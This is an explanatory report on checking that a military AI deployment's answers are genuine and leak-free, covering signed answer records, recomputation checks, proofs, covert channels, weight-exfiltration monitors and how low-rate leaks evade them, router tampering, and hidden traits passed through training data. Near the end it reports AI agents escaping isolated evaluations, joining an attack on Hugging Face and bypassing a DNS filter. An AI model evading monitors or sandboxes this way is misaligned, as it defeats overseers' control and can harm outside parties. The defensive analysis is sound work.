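Suppose the navy's testers missed nothing and the host is running exactly the file they accepted. Tern 4.1 Gov answers the analyst's question with the names of three ships and a warning that one of the gaps may be a satellite fault. Any program that handles the answer on its way to her screen could still change it.

### What stands between the model and the reader

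The host's software adds the system prompt and retrieved reports to the model's input, and a filter or the display may change the answer afterwards. If a faulty search leaves out one position report, the model may give a different answer even though nobody has altered its output.

Agents add steps between the request and the final report. An agent working on the forty ships might query a position database, write a short program to compare the times and then draft the report. The model produces text at each step, and some of that text is instructions for other software. If a program between the model and the database changes "the last seven days" to "the last six", the model will reason correctly from incomplete data. The analyst will then receive a wrong report, even though it is exactly what the model wrote.

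A routing service may also sit in the path, forwarding each request to one of several models, managing accounts and spreading the load. GenAI.mil offers models from several suppliers, so it presumably has a component that does this. The connections from user to router and from router to supplier are usually both encrypted, but the router decrypts every message in between. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that a malicious router can therefore rewrite a model's instructions to tools or copy secrets.

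Some commercial routers tamper with traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 widely available routers, in which nine inserted malicious instructions into the models' output and 18 misused login credentials that passed through them. Two routers used techniques to avoid detection, so the true numbers may be higher. These rates don't apply to DoD's systems, but a compromised router inside a DoD platform would have the same access to the text.

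*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a trusted execution environment, so that only attested code sees the decrypted messages. The prototype blocked all four kinds of attack the researchers tried and slowed traffic only slightly. Like other systems that rely on such hardware, it would be vulnerable to someone who can open the machine.

### A supplier that stays in the path

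If a supplier hands over a copy of its model, the host controls most of these programs. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with DoD keeps the supplier in the path as well.

The contract lets DoD use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI sets three limits. The system can't be used for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's limit, because it applies only where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that later policy changes won't weaken this wording, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. On March 2 the company announced added wording against intentional domestic surveillance and said DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

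OpenAI backs up this wording with the classifiers and cleared staff it keeps in the deployment. It retains "full discretion" over its filters and can end the contract if DoD breaks the terms.

A classifier can enforce a limit only by stopping an answer or alerting a person. OpenAI's post doesn't specify which of these its classifiers do, or whether the user learns that one has intervened. Suppose Tern ran such a filter for the naval headquarters, which sends 2,000 requests a day, and the filter wrongly stopped one answer in 1,000. Two requests a day would get a refusal that the model didn't write. If an update to the filter raised the rate to one in 100, that number would rise to 20, although the model's weights had not changed. An audit that asks the model to pick numbers from a list would probably miss the update, because such questions rarely trigger a filter.

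DoD could ask for a filter version number with each answer, a distinct message whenever the filter intervenes, and notice before each update. None of these would weaken OpenAI's limits. OpenAI mentions none of them in its post, and outsiders can't tell whether DoD obtained them because so much of the public contract is blacked out.

### A signed record of each answer

Each time the model finishes an answer, the host could produce a record and sign all of it with its private key. For the analyst's question, the record would contain a hash of the complete input, including the system prompt and the retrieved reports, and a hash that identifies the model version. It would also list the temperature, the length limit and the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The remaining entries would be the time, a serial number and a hash of the output.

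The analyst's program can then hash the text it received and compare the result with the record. Changing even a comma after signing produces a mismatch. The host should therefore sign as soon as the model finishes, before any filter or template processes the text. If each later program signs a record of what it received and what it passed on, the navy can find where a change happened. For an answer shortened by the template that cuts at 1,200 characters, the model's record would contain the hash of the full answer, and the display's record would contain the hash of the shortened one.

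An insider could still delete or replace a record afterwards. To expose this, the host includes in each record the hash of the previous record. If somebody alters record 212 of 5,000, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in record 213. An insider with the signing key could rewrite every record from 212 to 5,000, so the host should also send the latest hash every hour to an office it doesn't control. Rewriting older records will then create a mismatch, and a missing serial number exposes a deletion.

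The records would take up little space. A hash is 32 bytes and a common type of signature is 64, so a record fits within a kilobyte. If the 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil each asked five questions a day, the records would total 6.5 gigabytes daily. A later check would also need the inputs and answers, which might take 20 kilobytes per question to store, or 130 gigabytes a day.

The main objection to signed receipts, raised in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), is that the host signs them, and the host is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A dishonest host could run a cheaper model and put the hash of Tern 4.1 Gov in every record. Attestation helps if the hardware releases the signing key only to approved software that has measured the weights. Even without attestation, a false record commits the host to a specific claim that an investigator can test months later, which makes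 it better evidence than an ordinary log that its owner can edit.

An answer can be false even when its record is perfect. If the database contains a false position report for one ship, the model may repeat it, and every hash and signature will be correct. The record would help an investigator find the false report, but only after someone doubted the answer.

### Why the same question gives different text

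The navy could test a record by running its own copy of Tern 4.1 Gov on the recorded input. The two answers may differ even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines explained the main reason for this in September 2025.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. If a machine keeps three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A common explanation for varying results is that the parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of additions changes from run to run.

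Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the main cause is instead variation in batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. The calculations that produce text give identical results when a chip repeats them on the same batch, but the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. The analyst's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was when she asked. The numerical differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token differs, the rest of the answer can too.

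The researchers asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

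The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 with the improved version of the fix, about 60 percent longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead suggests storing the weights in 16 bits but doing the calculations in 32, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

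A 60 percent slowdown may be acceptable for a narrow classified system with few users. A checker with the same chips and software could compare answers character by character and detect even a single altered digit. The answers could differ again with a different chip or a newer version of the software.

### Checking with a tolerance for noise

Most hosts won't rebuild their software, so researchers have designed checks that allow for small numerical differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens, its software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It compresses these into 258 bytes, or about eight kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

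The checker feeds the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is faster than generating the answer because the chip can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Checking output from a model with 13 billion weights took 81 milliseconds.

Ong and colleagues accept a fingerprint if at most 38 of its 128 values differ clearly in size and the remaining differences are small. Honest runs on other chips and software had at most 28 such clear differences. Adding a system prompt that told the model to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but that result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the limits after looking at the errors in much of the same data. They report that small prompt changes, slight further training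 and 8-bit rounding are much harder to detect.

A bigger problem for the analyst is that altered text can pass the check. Suppose the host changes "three ships" to "two ships" after the model has finished, then runs the altered text through the real Tern 4.1 Gov and saves that fingerprint. The check succeeds because the fingerprint shows only what the model calculates when it reads the text, not that the model wrote it.

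*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. A checker who knows the random seed can work out which token the software should have picked at every point, and in the paper's tests more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differs, the method measures how far it fell short of the expected one. With 300 tokens, the method separated copies rounded to 4 bits from unaltered ones almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed for several types of chip, the method had trouble detecting the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

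These figures are for changes that affect a whole service. In a 1,000-token answer, up to 20 tokens might differ for innocent reasons, and an average over the answer could hide one altered word among them. The navy should therefore also look at the single largest gap. Changing "three" to "two" would stand out if the model was almost certain of "three", but would look like rounding noise if the model was nearly undecided. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores sensitive to rare large gaps were better at catching occasional faults, though their experiments didn't target a single, deliberately changed word.

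The checker needs the weights, the complete input, the seed and the host's exact method of choosing tokens. A DoD test team with its own copy of Tern 4.1 Gov could have all four. A customer of a closed cloud service lacks the weights and usually the seed, so somebody with access would have to do the checking.

### How many answers to check

Suppose somebody alters one percent of the answers on the headquarters' system, and the check always recognizes an altered answer. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the navy catches the tampering about 95 percent of the time. At 1,000 tokens each, the 300 answers total 300,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the check would cost about a dollar, plus the cost of processing the inputs.

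If the check also wrongly flags one unaltered answer in 100, the navy would expect three false alarms alongside the three altered answers. Someone would have to rerun all six more carefully, ideally on the same type of chip the host uses.

Random checks almost never catch rare tampering. If one answer in a million is altered, 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding an altered answer. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about three million checks, which would cost about $9,000 at $3 per million tokens. DoD could afford that, but if a saboteur changes a single answer to an admiral, the navy will catch it only by checking that answer.

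If a single altered answer could do serious harm, the navy could check every answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a chip processes text three to five times as fast as it generates it, so this would take roughly 20 to 33 percent more computing. For 2,000 requests a day, that is little extra computing.

The host must not know in advance which answers the navy will check, since it could behave honestly only for those. Signed records help because they commit the host to every answer before the navy draws its sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this approach to train a model on computers that its developers didn't control. Validators could check work with the TOPLOC method up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it, and they gave rewards or penalties according to the result. Penalties should deter a company that wants to cut costs, but they would do little to deter an employee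 who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a cloud deployment like OpenAI's, DoD may not have the weights it would need to recompute an answer. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle solve this by letting the host prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced the answer. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the host translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a file showing that they all hold. Anyone with the commitment can check the file.

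Making the file takes far longer than producing the answer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 to 526 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2 models, which are tiny by current standards, and only 16 tokens of text. An earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-weight Llama model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a lighter method, which commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then discloses only selected values. Some of these are model weights, which a supplier of closed models might not agree to disclose.

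Recent systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents. If time and cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving as many tokens from Tern 4.1 Gov would take about 19 minutes and cost about 80 cents. That is too slow for every question but feasible for the few answers a day on which a commander will act. Sable's proof covers every generated token and the random choices behind them, so a change to even one word would be detected.

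Sable isn't zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models or an auditor whom the supplier trusts. He also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one chip for a Llama model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default its proof covers one token of an answer, and it doesn't check the random choices. Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but these limits are specific enough for others to verify.

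Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding doesn't fit the equations. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number Qwen model's most probable token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. The navy would therefore have to evaluate and deploy the whole-number version, or the proof would concern a model the analyst isn't using.

Song tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the original calculation. Song measured 450 seconds of chip time for the prototype on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At the default settings, a host could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, and Song says that detecting small changes to the text is not a goal of the system. This might catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it wouldn't protect the ship count.

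For now, a military that holds the weights should check answers by recomputing them, which takes less processing than proofs and can cover every answer. Proofs make more sense where the supplier won't share its weights, but even there DoD might find it easier to have a cleared inspector rerun answers with the supplier's permission.

### Content credentials and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for content credentials. A camera or an editing program attaches a signed statement to a file. The statement contains a hash of the content and describes who or what made the file and how it was edited. A viewer's software can check the signature and the hash. The NSA's January 2025 guidance on content credentials covers multimedia, such as images and video.

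Published media need a credential that travels with the file, because a photograph may pass through many people before anyone asks where it came from. Taking a screenshot removes the credential, and some websites strip it out on upload, so a missing credential proves very little.

The analyst has a direct connection to the host and already knows that a machine wrote the answer. She needs to know which version wrote it and whether anyone changed it, and she can check both with a signed record. If she copies one sentence into a message to her commander, a credential attached to the original document is not copied with it, but she can paste the record's serial number next to the sentence. Credentials would be more useful for the model's inputs. If a satellite image carried a signature from the ground station, the host could reject a substitute before it reached the model.

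A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text itself. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then slightly favors one half. Someone with the key counts how many tokens come from the favored half. In an ordinary text of 200 tokens, about 100 do. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Watermarks work poorly on short answers because at least 13 of 20 tokens, the same share, would fall in the favored half by chance about 13 percent of the time.

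Watermarks are meant to help readers, such as a teacher grading an essay or a website screening reviews, tell whether a machine wrote a text. They survive small edits, which is useful for that purpose but a drawback for an analyst who needs to know whether an output was altered. If somebody changed "three ships" to "two ships", that could change whether that token and the next one count as favored. An answer with 130 favored tokens out of 200 would still have at least 128, and it would pass the watermark check.

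## Can serving systems and release pipelines leak data or carry hidden changes?

Even if the answer an analyst receives matches its signed record word for word, a program on the same server could have copied her question to someone else without changing the answer or the record.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) points out two ways that running someone else's program can harm a customer. The program may do its job badly, or it may pass the customer's data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak generally leaves none. If Tern 4.1 Gov miscounts the forty ships, somebody may notice when a missing one turns up in port. The headquarters may never find out that a rival navy has learned which forty ships it is watching.

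Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, called the task of preventing a program from leaking the data it processes the confinement problem. He noted that a program could get around ordinary access controls by writing data to a file that its owner reads later, varying the amount on its bill, or slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program can observe. He used the term covert channel only for paths like the last one, which were not designed to carry information. Engineers now also use it for data hidden in ordinary traffic, such as a bill or a chatbot's answer. In a side channel, an observer can infer information from the size or timing of messages even if nobody is sending it deliberately.

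Lampson's strictest remedy was to forbid a confined program to call any other program, which he considered impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into each channel, for example by working out the bill from a published price list. Because this can slow a system down, he also suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could instead limit how fast each channel can carry data.

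### How much a speed limit protects

DoD adopted such limits in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed a channel as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most uses, and recommended that systems be able to record use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Developers of systems in the three highest classes had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the capacity of each. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) later gave vendors and evaluators practical advice on that search.

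DoD based these thresholds on the speed of old terminals and the drawbacks of slowing a system down, so they don't reflect the value of a particular secret. The protection they give depends on the secret's size. At 100 bits per second, a one-terabyte weight file, about the size of Reflection's Beam, would take roughly 2,500 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds.

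The analyst's secrets are also small. A position accurate to about 100 meters takes 37 bits, so the positions of all forty ships take 1,480 bits. A list of which ships switched off their transmitters takes one bit per ship.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte weight file | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |
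| Positions of forty ships | 1,480 | 15 seconds | 25 minutes | 4 hours |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Which of the forty went dark | 40 | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 minutes |

A speed limit therefore protects secrets that are useful only in bulk, such as weights, training archives or a year of prompts. It does almost nothing for keys, positions and yes-or-no facts, which need other measures. Tern's signing key can stay in a hardware module that signs files without releasing the key. A ship's position becomes less useful as the ship moves. At one bit every ten seconds, the forty positions would take four hours to leak, and by then a ship making 15 knots would be 60 nautical miles away. The list of ships that interest the navy stays sensitive for much longer, so the navy has to close the path altogether or keep the list off machines it doesn't trust.

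The limit also has to cover all the machines together. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different piece of the weight file at 100 bits per second, the thief would have the whole file in about three months.

### Weights hidden in answers

The navy can't block every path out of the server, because the server has to send answers. A language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence, and whoever controls the server could hide data in the choice between them while the answers still read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) works out how to limit theft by this method.

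In one design, a gateway logs every input, output and random seed, and an isolated computer re-runs a random sample with a trusted copy of the model, much like the recomputation checks on outputs. In experiments, rounding differences left real doubt about the expected token at only about 2 percent of positions. Without a check, one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 could carry up to 17 bits of hidden data. If the check accepts one token at 98 percent of positions and two at the rest, that limit falls to an average of 0.02 bits per token.

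Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, a thief trying to stay hidden could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing traffic's capacity. At that rate, with roughly a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Tern releases a new version every four months, so the stolen model would be outdated by then.

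That estimate assumes that the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as the timing of messages, and cannot alter the logs or predict which answers the checker will sample. The check also misses any leak that the model learned in training, because the trusted copy would produce the same text. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1 percent in one passage and 0.01 percent in another. At a headquarters that generates a million tokens a day, the first figure could mean up to 10,000 wrongly flagged tokens a day and the second about 100.

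*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up study, tested raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier rule classed as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this raised false alarms on nearly all the honest traffic and missed every transfer by an attacker who didn't know the random seeds. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the scores of many tokens, so this result counts against only one simple way of using their method. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both studies.

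The newer monitor checks whole answers and combines the evidence over time. It first estimates from honest traffic how often answers contain suspicious mismatches. It then keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each answer by a factor above 1 if the answer is suspicious and below 1 if it is ordinary. If the server is honest, the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Allowing for errors in the initial estimate, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs. In tests it caught every transfer by the attacker without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

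An attacker who knew the seeds could avoid detection by sending less data. On one Qwen model, the monitor never detected a leak of about 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, a headquarters server producing a million tokens a day would leak a 256-bit key in about 12 minutes, but a one-terabyte file would take some 700,000 years. A large public service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak the same file in about three years.

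These results are for models with at most 32 billion weights. The monitor also needs to learn again whenever the serving software or the mix of questions changes, because its guarantee holds only under the conditions in which it learned. Keeping it up to date would be easier on a narrow classified system than on GenAI.mil, where suppliers and users keep changing.

### Bills, logs and traffic patterns

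Lampson's example of a bill that leaks data still applies. Suppose Tern charges by the token, and the host reports the length of each answer so that Tern can prepare an invoice. If answers run to at most 1,024 tokens, each reported length can carry 10 bits. At 2,000 requests a day, that makes 20,000 bits, or 0.23 bits per second, which is above the rate at which DoD in 1985 recommended recording a channel's use. A single monthly total would carry about 26 bits, and the navy would lose nothing by sending only that.

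The same reasoning applies to telemetry, meaning the error reports, performance figures and alerts that software sends back to its maker. A report that a filter intervened 14 times today reveals far less than the 14 prompts themselves. A supplier that runs its own filters, as OpenAI says it does for DoD, probably needs some telemetry to do so. DoD and the company would have to agree on what each report contains.

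Encrypted traffic can leak information without an insider's help. Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to pick out the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, the best programs scored above 98 percent on a measure of how well they found rare targets without false alarms.

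They then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations with no false alarms. The estimate is based on a single topic, and the eavesdropper has to learn the pattern by sending many questions to the same service. A foreign intelligence service would find that hard to do with Tern 4.1 Gov on a classified network, and would also need access to the network's traffic. DoD staff who use commercial services over the internet are easier targets.

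McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. Each remedy weakened the attack, but none stopped it. The attack worked less well on models from Google and Amazon than on most others, perhaps because those services already send tokens in larger groups.

For a classified system, Lampson's principle suggests the stronger remedy of letting the customer fix the size and timing of messages in advance. The server could finish each answer, pad it to a standard length and send it at a set interval, with dummy messages when it has no answer to send. The analyst would wait a few more seconds for the first word, which is a minor drawback on a secret network.

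Users of a shared server can also spy on one another. To save time, the server may store its work on the beginning of one prompt and reuse it for another prompt that begins the same way. The second answer then arrives sooner, and earlier research summarized by McDonald and Bar Or has shown that a user can use this difference to test guesses about what others have asked. The host can prevent this by never reusing work between users with different access rights, but the server will run more slowly.

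### The people who maintain the system

Traffic limits do little against a person who has permission to look at the system. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain DoD cloud systems. US staff with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what a command would do. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based teams for this work. ProPublica's report did not identify any theft or sabotage through the arrangement.

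The arrangement formally put a cleared person between the foreign engineers and the data. The escort's clearance is evidence of loyalty, but not of the ability to recognize a harmful command. The disputed Accenture case raises a similar issue because the contractor who allegedly connected a personal AI agent to NIPRNet already had access to the system.

The navy could ask Tern's engineers for written repair instructions. A navy engineer who understands the software would test them on a copy of the system that contains no real prompts, then run them on the live system while a separate program recorded the session. Somebody would remove the prompts and answers from any diagnostic file before it went back to Tern. Access would end when the job was finished. Repairs would take longer, and the navy would need engineers as capable as Tern's, who are in short supply.

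### New weights and new software

Limiting transfer speed does not help keep out a harmful change, because the navy has to let in an 800-gigabyte file and the change may need only a tiny part of it.

New weights can contain a backdoor that testing misses, but the host can at least keep program code out of the files that hold them. Some older formats for model files allow code that runs when a computer opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a host can keep out such code with little effort by accepting only these formats.

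Serving software is program code, so the host can't apply the same rule to it. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program that forwards requests to many companies' models, and the malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. The attackers uploaded the files directly to the index, so reviewing the project's public source code would not have revealed the malicious part. A classified network can't download from that index, but a contractor might copy a package from it onto the disk that crosses the air gap.

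### Traits hidden in training data

Developers now train models partly on text written by other models. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions. They told one model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers often shared the preference. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning and showed that it can also pass on harmful behavior.

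The finding matters to the navy because Tern might use another model to write training exercises for 4.2 Gov. If that model were biased toward one shipping company, a reviewer could read every exercise and find no mention of ships. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard checks of training data would miss the signal.

It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions such as what its favorite animal was. After it trained on numbers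 generated by a model with a preference for wolves, that share rose to 50.4 percent with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9 percent with no system prompt.

This should reassure a laboratory that retrains all of a model's weights. It is less reassuring for a headquarters that adapts an open model on a small budget, since LoRA is a common way to do that and the headquarters may well keep the same system prompt in service. Testers should therefore test a model with both the system prompt used in training and the one it will have in service. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's team had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

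Other experiments used ordinary language instead of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred dolphins wrote faithful paraphrases of existing text, and a second model learned from them. Paraphrases unrelated to dolphins raised the second model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and paraphrases that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points. The evidence comes only from cases where both models were the same, and tests across different models have given mixed results.

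Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026 that a variant they call phantom transfer does work between model families, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. They used open-ended writing tasks and removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the bias. Their filters failed even when the researchers specified what to look for. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) classes both the number lists and phantom transfer as covert influence, in which a bias appears in a different domain from the training data.

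Detection may improve. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that fairly simple statistics about a dataset's wording can match it to one of a small set of known biases, and can suggest a topic when the bias is unknown. Hadley and Gultepe found that the changes a dataset would make to a model correlate with the internal signal that produced the bias, which may give auditors another test. Neither method is a routine check yet, so for now it is probably more useful to record which model wrote each dataset and test that model directly. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that both measures may still work.

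### Records of how a release came about

Software engineers already have ways to keep such records. A build turns source code into the program that a server runs. If the build is reproducible, anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical file. Tern and the navy could each build the serving software and compare hashes. A saboteur who inserted code during Tern's build would have to insert the same code during the navy's to avoid detection.

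In-toto, an open-source framework, covers every step of a release pipeline. Whoever performs a step signs a statement listing its input and output files and their hashes. The project's owner signs a plan listing the required steps and who may perform them. If the source code leaves review with one hash and reaches the build with another, the final check fails.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can rely on a build record. At the first level, a record exists. At the second, a hosted build service has made and signed it. At the third, the service also prevents builds from interfering with one another and keeps the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions. If LiteLLM's genuine releases had always come with such records and users had required them before installing, the malicious versions would have been rejected, because the project's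 build service hadn't made them.

These methods work only partly for weights. Repeating Tern's training would be extremely expensive and might not produce the same weights, because rounding can differ between runs. Tern could still sign a record of each dataset's hash, the account that added it, the training code and the resulting weights file. The record wouldn't reveal that the engineer's 2,000 shipping reports were doctored, but it would show that he had added them and whether anyone else had approved them.

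Separating duties, so that whoever approves a change can't also write or install it, would make his task harder. He would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. At the navy, one officer could check Tern's signatures and records while another, who reports to a different superior, loads the files.

DoD's 1985 criteria required developers of higher-class systems to have tools for comparing a new version with the previous one and confirming that it contained only the intended changes. This works well for serving software, because a reviewer can read the altered lines, but not for new weights, because a comparison can't show what the changes do.

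### One-way transfer and isolation

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, one side of an optical link has only a light source and the other has only a sensor. If Tern's files enter the classified network through a diode, a compromised server inside can't send anything back along that path. The sender also gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it may send the file twice and include hashes for the receiver to check. The diode doesn't filter incoming data, so it won't stop a model with a backdoor.

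The headquarters still has to send some information to less secret networks, such as a warning to an allied ship. A person normally reviews it first, and the format affects how much hidden data can get past them. A 1,000-token answer can hide a lot of data. If the reviewer instead marks three ships on a form that lists all forty, there are only 9,880 possible forms, so the message can carry less than 14 bits.

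Software-based isolation is weaker, as two incidents at OpenAI have shown. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, according to an August investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

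Neither incident involved a classified network. But if the navy gives an agent software tools, it should assume the agent may find any gap in a filter. The security of a network with no return path doesn't depend on its designers having thought of every gap.

### When models write the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how closely people read the code.

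Rules for approving releases rely on the author and the reviewer making different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of planted faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent of the faults. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same faults, and then the second review adds nothing. Making the second reviewer a person or another developer's model would probably help.

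But people can review only so much code. If Tern's engineers write as much as before, and that is now a fifth of the total, there is five times as much to review. Without more reviewers, each line gets a fifth of the attention. The digital escorts had the same problem, since they approved work they couldn't properly judge.

Tern could focus its human reviewers on the small part of the serving software that chooses tokens, writes logs, opens network connections and handles keys. DoD's 1985 criteria similarly required the two highest classes of system to have a security-critical core small enough to analyze and test. If Tern isolates its own core properly, model-written changes to the rest of the software can go through a lighter review.

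The build record should name the model version that wrote or reviewed each change and the person responsible for that change. An agent that writes code should not hold the key that signs releases or be able to approve its own work. The same limits would have hindered the engineer, and they matter more for a model because investigators can't run a background check on it.

Signatures and reproducible builds work as well for model-written code as for any other, but they show only that the program matches its source. To judge the source, DoD would need to know what share of the changes to the security-critical core a person has read. It could ask every supplier for that figure with each release.
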